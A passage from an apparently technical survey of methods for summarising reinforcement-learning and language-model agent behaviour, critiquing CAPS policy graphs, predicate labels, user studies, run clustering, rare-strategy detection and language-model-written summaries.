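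CLTree splits states at gaps between the regions where the agent spends time, so it can miss a change in behaviour that occurs where there is no gap. For example, a car may brake on one side of a line and accelerate on the other, with no gap in the positions it visits. McCalmon and colleagues therefore add the action and the value estimate as extra coordinates. If the actions are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the tree can split the data in the empty space between those numbers.

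### Choosing the height of the tree

For users who don't want to pick a height themselves, CAPS picks the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(V(c) - \hat V(c)\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} H(c) \;+\; \alpha\,|C|$$

where $C$ is the set of groups at that height. $V(c)$ is the average value of the states in group $c$, and $\hat V(c)$ is the value that the graph's arrows imply. $H(c)$ is the entropy of the actions taken in the group, so it is low when a reader can tell what the agent will do there. The last term is a penalty for each node. The user sets $\alpha$, and the choice can decide the result, as in this invented example:

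| Height | Nodes | Value error | Action entropy | Total, α = 0.05 | Total, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

The larger penalty selects 8 nodes and the smaller one 15. In an extended version of the work, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) plot value error, action entropy and the total against the size of the graph. Value error and action entropy both fall as nodes are added, and the total has a turning point after which the gain in accuracy no longer justifies more nodes.

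The three terms have different units, which makes that turning point somewhat arbitrary. If we multiply every reward by 10, the agent's best behaviour stays the same, but the value error grows a hundredfold and outweighs the other two terms. The averages also count every node equally. Suppose the agent spends 80% of its time in one node, where it goes left or right equally often, and the rest in nine nodes where it always does the same thing. The average entropy is only 0.1 bits, although a reader would be unsure of the next action 80% of the time. The entropy used for the Atari graphs avoided this by weighting each cluster by its size.

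There is also a problem with the implied value, which both papers print as

$$\hat V(c) = \gamma \sum_{c'} \hat P(c' \mid c)\, V(c')$$

This leaves out the reward for the step itself. If each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, states that are three, two and one steps from the goal have values −3, −2 and −1. A graph with each state in its own group is exact, but the formula gives −2, −1 and 0, so every squared error is 1. A merged graph could score better than an exact one if its errors cancelled the missing reward. As with the sign in the Atari papers, the omission may be only a misprint.

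### Critical nodes

CAPS outlines some nodes in red as *critical*, meaning that it matters which action the agent takes there. It averages the policy's entropy over the states in each node and marks the nodes in the lowest tenth. For agents that don't output probabilities, it marks nodes with a large gap between the best and worst action values. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same gap as its importance score for selecting clips.

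Low entropy shows that the agent is sure of its choice, but not that the choice matters. An agent can be certain about walking straight down an empty corridor, for example. Because the rule labels a fixed share of nodes as critical, it labels some even in a task where nothing can go wrong.

The average entropy also has a use that McCalmon and colleagues do not mention. Suppose a node merges two equally common states, and the agent always goes left in one and always right in the other. The average entropy of its policy is zero, but the node's actions are half left and half right, so $H(c)$ is 1 bit. If the agent instead chose left or right with equal probability in both states, both numbers would be 1 bit. The difference between them therefore measures false randomness, which comes from merging states, at least when a node has enough steps for a good estimate. CAPS already computes both numbers,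 so it could print the difference on each node.

### Labels that are mostly true

The user supplies predicates such as "the car is moving fast", and sorts them into sets in which no two can be true at once. Someone also has to write code that tests each predicate, so a new task takes some programming. CAPS then labels each node in two steps:

1. Keep every predicate that is true in more than a share $\beta$ of the node's states.
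2. Join the predicates. Two from the same set get "or". Two from different sets get "and" if their correlation within the node is above a threshold $\delta$, and "or" otherwise.

Here is a node with ten states from a task in which a car drives in a valley:

| Number of states | Position | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | at the bottom | right slowly |
| 2 | at the bottom | left slowly |
| 1 | on the left slope | right slowly |
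| 1 | on the left slope | left slowly |

Let $\beta$ be 60%. "At the bottom" is true in eight states and "moving right slowly" in seven, so both go into the label. They are true together in six states, which gives a correlation of

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}\,\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.22$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2, the label is "at the bottom and moving right slowly". This is true of only six of the ten states, but the graph doesn't show that. If $\delta$ is 0.3, "or" replaces "and", which makes the label true of nine states but much less informative. Lowering $\beta$ to 25% adds "moving left slowly", so a reader can no longer tell from the label which way the car is going. One published label, for the pole-balancing task CartPole, has the same fault because it includes "cart is either moving left or right".

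Correlation is an odd way to choose between "and" and "or". If all ten states were at the bottom and nine were moving right slowly, "and" would be true of nine. But the correlation is undefined when a predicate never varies, because the formula divides zero by zero. In most programming languages, the test would then fail and the label would use "or". The published labels mostly use "and", so the code may treat this case separately. Counting how often the two predicates are true together would be simpler.

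McCalmon and colleagues designed the threshold to improve on Hayes and Shah's method, which they say accepts a predicate only if it is true in every state. Our node would get no label under that rule, since each predicate has at least two exceptions. A single unusual state is enough to remove a predicate, so labels disappear as the sample grows. The paper shows three CartPole nodes, and the strict rule gave one of them no label and another only "Cart is moving left".

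*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* confirms the problem for whole policies. In its tests on CartPole and Mountain Car, Hayes and Shah's method gave no information about when the agent takes each action, because every combination of predicates had occurred. The study also varied a similar threshold and turned the resulting descriptions into rules that predict the agent's action. Accuracy was 67.4% when the descriptions covered the most common 70% of each group and 63.1% when they had to cover everything. Ignoring exceptions therefore made the text a better guide to what the agent usually does, but the exceptions may be what interests someone looking for faults.

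CAPS adds the labels after clustering, so a bad choice of predicates can't change the nodes or arrows, but it could give the same label to two nodes in which the agent acts differently. The Barcelona researchers' graph for CartPole, by contrast, often dropped the pole until they found the right predicates. CLTree describes every node exactly, because its cuts form a box with definite limits, as an implementer's notes in *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (2012) point out. CAPS replaces these limits with words that are easier to read but less accurate.

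### The Mountain Car graph

In Mountain Car, a car has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Each label combines one of five positions, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", with one of five kinds of movement.

A reader starts at the node "at the bottom and moving right slowly", where the agent switches among all three actions, rocking the car back and forth until it is high on the left slope. The node for that position is critical, and there the agent usually stops accelerating and lets the car roll. In the next nodes, the car climbs the right slope quickly and reaches the goal.

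McCalmon and colleagues attribute the switching at the bottom to the agent's random policy. But a car building momentum has to push one way on the way out and the other way on the way back. If the node merges the two directions, an agent with a deterministic policy would look just as random. We can't tell from the graph which explanation is right, but we could from the difference between the two entropies.

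The task is also an unusual one to summarise with a graph, because its state is only two numbers, position and velocity. We could draw the whole policy as a map with one colour for each action, without merging any states, and trace a run across it. Graphs are more useful in tasks with too many variables for such a map.

### Fidelity on five tasks

McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity on Blackjack, CartPole, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car and Cliffworld, a small grid beside a cliff. They used about 2,000 time steps for each task and averaged the results over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat the graphs of Zahavy and colleagues and of Topin and Veloso on every task except Cliffworld (called "Gridworld" in this part of the 2022 paper), where Topin and Veloso's method did better. The researchers explain that the agent there is so predictable that the older method can memorise which action goes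 with which state. That method also separates states by action first, while CAPS allows some nodes with mixed actions to keep the graph small.

Fidelity was similar for agents trained with two different algorithms, one of which produces random policies. But fidelity scores are hard to interpret for a random policy. If an agent picks each of three actions a third of the time, even a perfect model of it will predict only a third of its actions.

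The action is one of the coordinates that define the groups, so the test has to place each new state in a node without using its action. Otherwise the prediction would be based partly on the action being predicted. McCalmon and colleagues do not explain in their description of the test how they handled this.

### A user study with three frames

The abstract of the paper reports that people identified both the agent's situation and its next action 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best method. These figures come from the 20 people in each group who took longest. The results for everyone are less dramatic:

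| Graph shown | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Selecting the slow answers discards more than half of the participants, though those answers may well be more careful. The gap between 70% and 16% is already large.

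The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw one of three frames from a Mountain Car run and had to say which node of the graph it belonged to. They then learned the correct node and had to say what the agent would do next.

People without a graph chose the right action 3% of the time, far below the 33% they would get by guessing among the three. They presumably expected the car to drive towards the flag. The researchers had picked this task because the agent's behaviour is surprising, so the frames suited the study's purpose, but we can't take 3% as typical of what people know about an agent without help.

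The first question mainly tests how well the nodes are labelled. Topin and Veloso's nodes had no text, and only one person in 39 found the right node. The pictures in Zahavy and colleagues' graph helped, and the words in CAPS helped more. This is good evidence for the unsurprising conclusion that people need to be told what a node stands for. Even with labels, the task was awkward because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a still frame does not show velocity.

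By the second question, everyone knew the node and only had to read the action from the graph. Eight of the ten CAPS users who had picked the wrong node now answered correctly, but fewer than half of the people in the other two groups did. Trouble finding the node without labels can't explain these errors. The other two graphs may have shown actions less clearly, or they may have shown the wrong actions for these frames.

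Participants could answer both questions without following an arrow from one node to the next. A plain list, with entries such as "high up on the left slope: coast", would have been enough. The study therefore supports the use of labelled groups with their actions, but it doesn't show whether the graph adds anything to them. A test of that would compare CAPS with the same graph without labels and with the same labels without arrows, and ask participants what the agent does several steps later.

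McCalmon and colleagues also showed people CAPS graphs of different sizes. The size the formula selected gave the best balance between correct answers and low action entropy. At every size, people who found the right node nearly always got the action right, so the choice of size matters mostly for helping readers find that node.

### What if the agent had done something else?

A policy graph shows what the agent does, but a reader may also want to know why it doesn't do something else. In 2023, Liu and colleagues added answers to such questions by forcing the agent to take a different action once in a critical node, then letting it follow its policy again. They recorded how many steps it took to finish and how likely it was to fail. In the Mountain Car version, the node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly" shows that the agent always coasts there, needs about 47 more steps,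 and has a 0% chance of failure.

We defined the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ by forcing one action and then following the policy. In a task where each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, the number of remaining steps is the action value with its sign reversed. The new figures are easier to understand than action values, and they cover actions that may never appear in the recorded runs.

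To estimate the chance of failure, Liu and colleagues train a small neural network on about 100,000 samples. This loses much of the advantage of a summary that needs only 500 steps of data, and the graph now depends on a second network that may make mistakes. The risk shown on each node is also an average over the merged states, so a 10% risk may mean that the forced action is certain to be fatal in one state out of ten.

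The Blackjack graph has a similar weakness. Its "End of Game" node covers both winning and losing, so a reader has to rely on the failure figures, which Liu and colleagues admit are not very clear for this game. The graph also shows the agent taking another card whenever its hand is worth 16 or less, although standard strategy is to stop at 13 to 16 when the dealer shows a card from 2 to 6. This looks like a flaw in the agent, but labels need only be true of most states in a node, so we would have to check the states themselves to be sure.

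In a second user study, students rated their confidence in understanding an agent from 0 to 3, studied its graph, asked up to three "what if" questions, and rated their confidence again. The abstract states that at least 68.2% became more confident. The detailed results are lower:

| Task | People | More confident | Unchanged | Less confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 51 | 29.4% | 51.0% | 19.6% |
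| Mountain Car | 44 | 47.7% | 34.1% | 18.2% |

The 68.2% would be 30 of the 44 people in the Mountain Car study, but only 21 reported an increase. The other nine may have started and ended at the top rating, with no room to rise. Average confidence in that task rose from about 1.9 to 2.5.

Participants gave their first rating before they saw the graph, and no group saw the graph without asking questions, so we can't separate the effect of the "what if" answers from that of the graph. Confidence can also rise without understanding, though here the two were somewhat related. In Mountain Car, 95% of those who became more confident correctly stated how many steps the agent would take, compared with 60% of those whose confidence stayed the same.

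### Larger graphs and easier agents

Mountain Car has one agent and two variables. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* adapted CAPS to teams by drawing one graph for each agent. For a search-and-rescue mission with nine agents and seven tasks, these graphs had 534 nodes in total. The paper's own method draws a diagram of the order in which the team completes its tasks, and that diagram had eight nodes for the same mission. In the user study, participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 of six questions with the new method and 3.1 with the adapted graphs.

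The summaries differ in size partly because each eight-node diagram describes one run, while the graphs describe 100. Those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, which would have about 800 nodes in total. Participants saw only the three most frequent plans and a table of who does what. That was evidently enough for most questions, but someone looking for an unusual run would not find it there.

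*ATA* (2025) addresses the trade-off by changing the agent. It trains the agent on merged states from the start, then clusters them so that each group has a single action. The resulting groups are both large and accurate, with fidelity up to 26.63% higher than that of earlier methods. In a user study, people's predictions became 35.7% more accurate on average. In CAPS, larger groups make the graph less accurate because the agent is already fixed and may act differently in neighbouring states. An agent trained on merged states has less opportunity to do so. Because the method requires training the agent this way from the start, it can't help people understand an agent that already exists.

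## Clustering whole runs to find strategies and rare behaviour (2022 to 2026)

All the graphs so far merge situations or histories, so they can fail to show which decisions belong together. For example, the predicate graph of the four rooms didn't show that the agent picks its route only once. Sorting the runs by route first fixes this, because a graph of the runs that take the upper route shows the agent going up and then right, with no choice of direction anywhere.

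Nobody can sort thousands of long runs by eye, so researchers turn each run into a vector and cluster the vectors. Ideally, all the runs in a cluster use the same strategy.

### Turning a run into a vector

The simplest vector counts what the agent did. Suppose a coding agent can read a file, edit it or run the tests:

| Run | Actions | Counts (read, edit, test) |
|---|---|---|
| P | read, edit, test, edit, test | 1, 2, 2 |
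| Q | edit, edit, test, test, read | 1, 2, 2 |
| R | the same as P, four times over | 4, 8, 8 |
| S | read, five times | 5, 0, 0 |

P and Q have the same action counts, although the agent tests after each edit in P and edits twice before testing in Q. By these counts, P is also closer to S, a run that only reads (distance 4.9), than to R, a longer run of the same kind as P (distance 9). Dividing the counts by the length of the run puts P and R at the same point, and counting pairs of consecutive actions separates P from Q.

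A second option is to feed the text of the run to a language model that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points. Because much of that text is about the task, a careful and a careless attempt at the same date-parsing bug may end up closer together than two careful attempts at different bugs.

The third option is a sequence encoder, a network trained on recorded runs that reads states, actions and rewards in order and outputs a vector for each. The average of these vectors represents the run. Nobody has to choose features, but nobody knows what the coordinates mean either. Averaging also dilutes short events. One step makes up 5% of the average in a run of 20 steps and 0.2% in a run of 500, so a single fatal mistake may hardly move a long run. (Some systems avoid this by clustering single steps, as *Taxi* (2026) does.)

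### Removing a cluster and retraining

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, cluster the runs that an agent learned from. Their agents train entirely on recordings and never act in the environment while learning. To find out which recordings led to a decision, the method follows these steps:

1. Turn each recorded run into a vector with a sequence encoder.
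2. Cluster the vectors with X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent in the same way on all the data except that cluster.
4. Find the new agents whose action differs most from the original agent's. If several tie, pick the one whose training data changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster it lacked.

The clusters therefore show where behaviour came from, which no policy graph does. In the two larger tasks, the researchers cut the recordings into pieces of 25 or 30 steps, so those clusters contain fragments of runs.

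The results are most convincing in a small grid world with 60 runs and ten clusters. Retraining without one cluster changed between 2% and 14% of the agent's decisions, and three clusters accounted for all the attributions. In *Seaquest*, with eight clusters, the retrained agents disagreed with the original on 90% to 94% of decisions, whichever cluster was missing. The game has 18 actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree 94% of the time. Retraining seems to have changed nearly all the decisions, and we can't tell how much the missing cluster contributed. A useful control would be to retrain an agent after removing the same number of random fragments.

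The attributions in *Seaquest* also don't match the clusters' importance. Training without one cluster cut the estimated value of the starting state from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster. It attributed 57% to two other clusters combined, but the agents trained without one or the other had slightly higher estimates than the original agent (87 and 89). Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original matches or exceeds all the others, but their own figures contradict this.

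They report clusters with meanings such as "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen". Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) reproduced the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They confirmed such meanings in the grid world, but only one of three in *Seaquest*. With 60 runs, they found that the clusters grouped runs of equal length. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) also warns that the clusters can be hard to interpret.

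### Equal rewards, different behaviour

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) clusters the runs of teams. In one of its tasks, three agents start at the same point and earn rewards by climbing any of three equally distant hills. Two training trials ended with similar total rewards, but the agents had settled on different hills. The clusters showed this at once, and also that one agent behaved the same way in both trials.

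Their method learns one vector for the team and one for each agent. A network tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's vector $z^i$, and training maximises

$$\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i) \;-\; \beta \times \text{penalty}$$

The penalty keeps each agent's vector predictable from the team's vector and keeps the team's vector close to a simple distribution. Two runs are close together if nearly the same imitation would reproduce both. The method needs no rewards and no access to the agents' networks.

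Clustering at both the agent and team levels is useful when agents have to coordinate. In a second task, two agents earn a reward if both go to region A, or if one goes to A and the other to B, but get nothing if both go to B. Each agent has two clusters, A and B, but the team has only three of the four possible combinations because no team settled on B and B. In one training run, the team kept switching between two joint behaviours, and the agents' separate vectors showed that only one agent was changing its behaviour.

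The most demanding test used OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which teams of hiders and seekers move boxes and ramps. Omidshafiei and colleagues mixed 100 runs from each of four stages of training, which people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defence". The clusters matched the labels well. But each label applies to a whole stage, so the match shows that the method can tell four policies apart, not that every run in the "fort building" cluster contains a fort.

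### What success rates hide about language-model agents

A success rate hides differences between agents in the same way as a total reward. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, examined 64,380 runs on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The runs came from 126 configurations, each a pairing of a language model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and workflow. They described each configuration by 16 features of its typical run, such as the share of actions spent exploring the code and how often one error follows another. K-means then sorted the configurations into five types:

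| Type | Configurations | Median turns | Exploration done in first quarter of run | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Compact, front-loaded | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

The first and fourth types resolve exactly the same share of issues, one in long searches and the other in about ten turns. Part of that difference comes from how turns are counted, since some frameworks log a whole stage of work as one turn. A team choosing how to improve an agent would want to know which type it has.

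Ma and colleagues also found that the same behaviour can be a good sign in one agent and a bad sign in another. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 configurations and less likely to succeed in 48. The researchers explain that one agent may produce errors because it is floundering, and another because it keeps testing and repairing its work. A cluster of "runs with many errors" drawn from all the configurations would mix these two kinds of run.

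Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection so far for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, with 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks. They analysed a sample of 27,803 runs covering 80 models. They used a language model to label what the agent did at every step, then turned the labels into 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. They added 107 features for word use and looked for features that rise and fall together across models. This technique, called *factor analysis*, places each model on a few scales instead of sorting runs into groups.

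Six scales emerged. One of them, "planful", is high for models that state what they will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 score among the highest and GPT-5.1 the lowest. Planfulness correlated with success at 0.38, so success rates account for only about 14% of its variation. The correlation may not mean that planning helps, since newer models are also more planful (a correlation of 0.42) and may succeed more often for other reasons. The scale measures only the plans a model writes down, so a model that plans silently would score low.

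In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) identified 15 recurring patterns from a language model's summaries of 2,981 runs by agents using desktop software. One pattern, switching to a different tool partway through, occurred in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

### Ten clips and a strategy used in 1% of runs

These studies describe what agents usually do. Someone checking an agent for safety may care more about a strategy that it uses once in a hundred runs. If we draw ten runs at random and watch a clip of each, the chance that at least one of them shows the strategy is

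$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

We would need to watch 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the strategy. A clustering algorithm can easily fail to find the strategy, even though it processes every run.

Suppose each run is a point on a line. The 9,900 ordinary runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 100 runs of the rare strategy are all at exactly 5. Hardly any ordinary run lies beyond 4, so a person looking at a plot would see the rare group immediately. K-means with two clusters searches for the division with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres.

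If one cluster holds exactly the rare runs, they contribute nothing to the total. Each ordinary run contributes 1 on average, so the total is 9,900.

If we cut the ordinary runs in half at zero instead, each half has a variance of $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 0.363, so they contribute about 3,598. The rare runs fall into the upper half, whose mean is 0.798. Adding them to its 4,950 ordinary runs costs

$$\frac{4950 \times 100}{5050}\,(5 - 0.798)^2 \approx 1731$$

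The total is about 5,330, far below 9,900. K-means therefore splits the common behaviour into two clusters and puts the rare strategy in one of them, where it makes up 2% of the cluster. A reader would mistake the common behaviour for two strategies and miss the rare one, which is the important one.

Starting the algorithm at the correct centres, 0 and 5, doesn't help. The boundary is then at 2.5, and about 60 ordinary runs lie beyond it. The algorithm groups them with the rare runs, which lowers that cluster's centre to about 4.2. The boundary moves down as a result and brings in more ordinary runs. This continues until the boundary is close to zero.

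Isolating the rare runs gives the lower total squared distance only if they are about nine standard deviations away. Using more clusters can also help isolate them. With three clusters, the lowest total still comes from leaving the rare runs in a larger group, but with four they get a cluster almost to themselves. Real vectors have many coordinates along which ordinary runs vary, and k-means can use an extra cluster to split the ordinary runs along any of them instead of isolating the rare ones.

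The *silhouette* is a common score for comparing clusterings. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all points, and higher is better. In our example it is about 0.76 when the rare runs have their own cluster and just over 0.5 when the main group is split in half. The right clustering scores higher, but k-means with two clusters never produces it, so comparing silhouettes would find it only if someone added it to the candidates.

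Researchers also discard small groups by choice. Ma and colleagues got silhouette scores of 0.40 for four clusters, 0.32 for five and 0.29 for six. They chose five because four merged two types they wanted to keep apart, while six split off a group of three configurations. That was reasonable for a study of common types, but in a search for unusual agents, those three would be the first to examine. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) clustered an agent's outputs over repeated runs of one task. They got groups of 58 and 37 outputs, plus three single outputs that they treated as negligible. Zhao and colleagues dropped features that depended on a few runs, since they were looking for stable traits. They also took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and framework, and a strategy that appears in 1% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in a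 sample of 30.

### Density and outlier scores

*Density-based clustering* looks for crowded regions instead of small squared distances. The best-known algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A core point has at least that many points within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other share a cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point, and the algorithm labels the remaining points as noise.

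With a radius of 0.1 and a minimum of 50, DBSCAN puts the 100 rare runs, which all sit at one point, in one cluster and nearly all the ordinary runs in another. About 140 ordinary runs at the two ends become noise. If we raise the minimum to 150, the rare runs become noise too, together with about 540 ordinary ones. If we keep the minimum at 50 and raise the radius to 2, all the runs join a single cluster. To choose good settings, we need a rough idea of how common and how uniform the rare strategy is, which is what we were trying to find out. Real runs of one strategy also differ from each other, so they are less densely packed than 100 identical points.

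An outlier score ranks runs by how unusual they are, and a person reads them from the top. If the score is the distance to the centre of all the data, the 100 identical rare runs take the first 100 places. If it is the distance to the tenth-nearest run, they score zero, the most ordinary score possible, because each has 99 identical neighbours.

Distance to the centre becomes less useful as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose each run has 100 independent coordinates and the rare runs are unusual in only one of them. The squared distance to the centre averages 100 for ordinary runs and 124 for rare ones. About 5% of ordinary runs are at least that far out, so a reader would work through about 500 of them before reaching a typical rare run. Outlier scores also rate each run separately, so they do not show that 100 of the unusual runs are unusual in the same way.

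If we also have runs from another agent, we can look for differences between the two sets. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses a language model to summarise agents' actions, turns the summaries into vectors, and searches for patterns distinctive of one population. In our example, if an earlier version of the agent had no runs near 5, the 100 new ones would stand out however small their share. This method misses faults that both versions share, as do groups chosen to show how training changed an agent.

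### Strategy, task or length?

Even in a clear cluster, the runs may be alike because they attempt the same kind of task, come from the same framework, or are all long, rather than because they share a strategy.

The first check is to count how the tasks and frameworks are distributed over the clusters. If 90% of a cluster consists of database tasks, it is probably a task type. We can then cluster the runs of each task separately and see whether the same groups return. When there are too few runs per task for that, we can subtract the effects of the task and framework from each feature first. Zhao and colleagues fit the model

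$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{framework}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e$$

where $y$ is the value of a feature in one run, $\mu$ is a constant and $e$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. They subtract the estimated task and framework terms. Including the model's term prevents a framework that is used mostly by one model from absorbing that model's habits. The subtraction removes only average differences, though, so two tasks that call for different combinations of actions may still form separate clusters.

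They also keep a feature only if it passes three tests, which would work for clusters too. A model's share of runs in a cluster should be similar in two random halves of the data. Models with a high share on one task should tend to have a high share on others. And the shares should differ between models by more than chance. (A strategy that every model uses equally often would fail the last test, so it suits comparisons between models better than a search for strategies.)

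Length is the hardest effect to remove. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, which suggests that long runs are a sign of trouble. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) repeated the comparison within single tasks, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. There the result reversed, and the successful agents took more steps. An invented example shows how both can be true:

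| Task | Hasty agent | Thorough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 30 steps, failed | 40 steps, solved |
| Hard | 50 steps, failed | 60 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks take longer. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents get different results, the successful run is longer. A cluster of long runs would therefore mix runs on hard tasks with runs by thorough agents.

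Longer runs also give every behaviour more chances to occur. In the desktop study, agents switched tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. If failed runs were 2.3 times as long and switching were equally likely at every step, we would see the same gap.

One test for this is to sort runs by length and see how often the behaviour occurs in each quarter of the runs. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) did so for 914 runs that failed to produce a correct fix. "Confused thrashing", in which the agent makes attempt after attempt, rose from 10.5% of the shortest quarter to 52.9% of the longest. Spoiling a nearly correct fix stayed at 10% to 11% throughout, so length can't explain that pattern. But a pattern that rises with length may still be real. Agents that thrash probably have long runs because they are thrashing, and correcting for length would remove the behaviour we want to find.

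Another approach is to cluster only the first 20 steps or so of each run, which makes the lengths equal. For coding agents, these steps may still include many of the decisive errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,184 failed runs. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, although the first visible evidence of it typically came around step 16. Finding strategies that begin late in a run would require a later window.

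People should also read some runs from each cluster, chosen at random from the whole cluster, not just near its centre. If ten randomly chosen runs all show the strategy, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the cluster does. Ten runs are too few to find a rare strategy among all the runs, but enough to check what most of a cluster has in common.

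## Summaries written by language models (2023 to 2026)

Reading runs from a cluster takes time, and someone still has to describe what they have in common. CAPS builds its labels from predicates, so they can mention only what a user thought of in advance. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) instead used a language model to write the explanation freely. It named *hallucination* as the main difficulty, because a language model may present false information as fact and nobody knew how to prevent this in explanations of an agent's behaviour.

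### Guessing the obvious strategy

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain an action, they take the path through the tree that leads to it, a series of tests such as whether a room is unexplored, and ask a language model to put the path into words.

The method explains single actions, but one experiment also matters for summaries. In a simulated rescue mission, the agents either deal with rubble and victims as they find them or explore the building first. The researchers picked moments when an agent's behaviour fitted both strategies and had GPT-4 explain it. An expert then checked how often the explanation named the right strategy, with 20 moments for each figure:

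| What GPT-4 received | Agents that rescue first | Agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing about past behaviour | 70% | 0% |

Without information about the behaviour, GPT-4 apparently assumed that a rescue team would carry out rescues. Adding examples did not correct this assumption, but adding the tree did. Each path through a tree covers every state that passes the same tests, so in this small case, merging states revealed something that examples did not, although the reader was a language model rather than a person. People may not notice such mistakes, since Zhang and colleagues found in their user studies that laypeople struggled to identify invented facts.

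### Clustering sentences

Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *CODEX*, avoid invention by building the summary from recorded sentences. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe each step of a run with sentence templates. Some of these "tags" give the current state, such as "The door is closed", and recur at every step. Others mark an event, such as "The player picks up the key".
2. Turn each tag into a vector with MiniLM, a small language model for comparing sentences.
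3. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a mapping method similar to t-SNE, and group them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN.
4. Use a topic model, which looks for typical words and phrases, to pick a representative tag from each cluster. Add any tag in the cluster whose similarity to it is below 0.6.
5. Put the chosen tags in order of time.

This method merges sentences instead of states. A single time step produces several tags, which may fall into different clusters. The result has no arrows or frequencies, and each summary covers only one run.

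Mathes and colleagues tested the method on 100 runs of MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. One 24-step run produced 145 tags, nine clusters and an 11-line summary. The summary described picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. Across the 100 runs, 98.6% of tags joined a cluster, and the average silhouette score was 0.90. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, one run produced 530 tags, 12 clusters and a 15-line summary, with a silhouette score of 0.61.

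Little can be learned about the agent from the high scores in MiniGrid. "The door is closed" repeats word for word until the door opens, and identical sentences have identical vectors, so they are bound to form a tight cluster. An agent that wandered at random would probably score about the same, because its tags would come from the same templates. The silhouette score also doesn't measure whether the 11 lines are the right ones. Mathes and colleagues judged that by reading summaries themselves, without reference summaries or a user study.

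They also clustered the agent's internal states, each a list of 2,048 numbers. In the 24-step run, the states formed three clusters, with boundaries when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. This result is more interesting than the tag scores because nobody had written a template for those numbers. In *StarCraft II*, however, HDBSCAN labelled every internal state as noise.

A summary that copies recorded sentences can still be unreliable. In the *StarCraft II* run, the summary omitted the tags about units forming and dissolving groups when clusters needed at least 20 members, because those tags counted as noise. They returned when the researchers lowered the minimum to 10. The tags can also be wrong or misleading. One line of the summary has a unit moving closer to a shard from step 24 to step 49, while another has a player collecting the same shard at step 28. Either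 the game reused the shard's number or the tagging was wrong. A unit crossing the map also gets closer to some shards whichever one it is heading for, so a reader may wrongly infer that it is pursuing them.

### A description of fifty runs

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, let the language model do the merging. Their method, SySLLM, works as follows:

1. Run the agent, 50 times in MiniGrid. Translate every observation and action into words by fixed rules, and log them with the reward.
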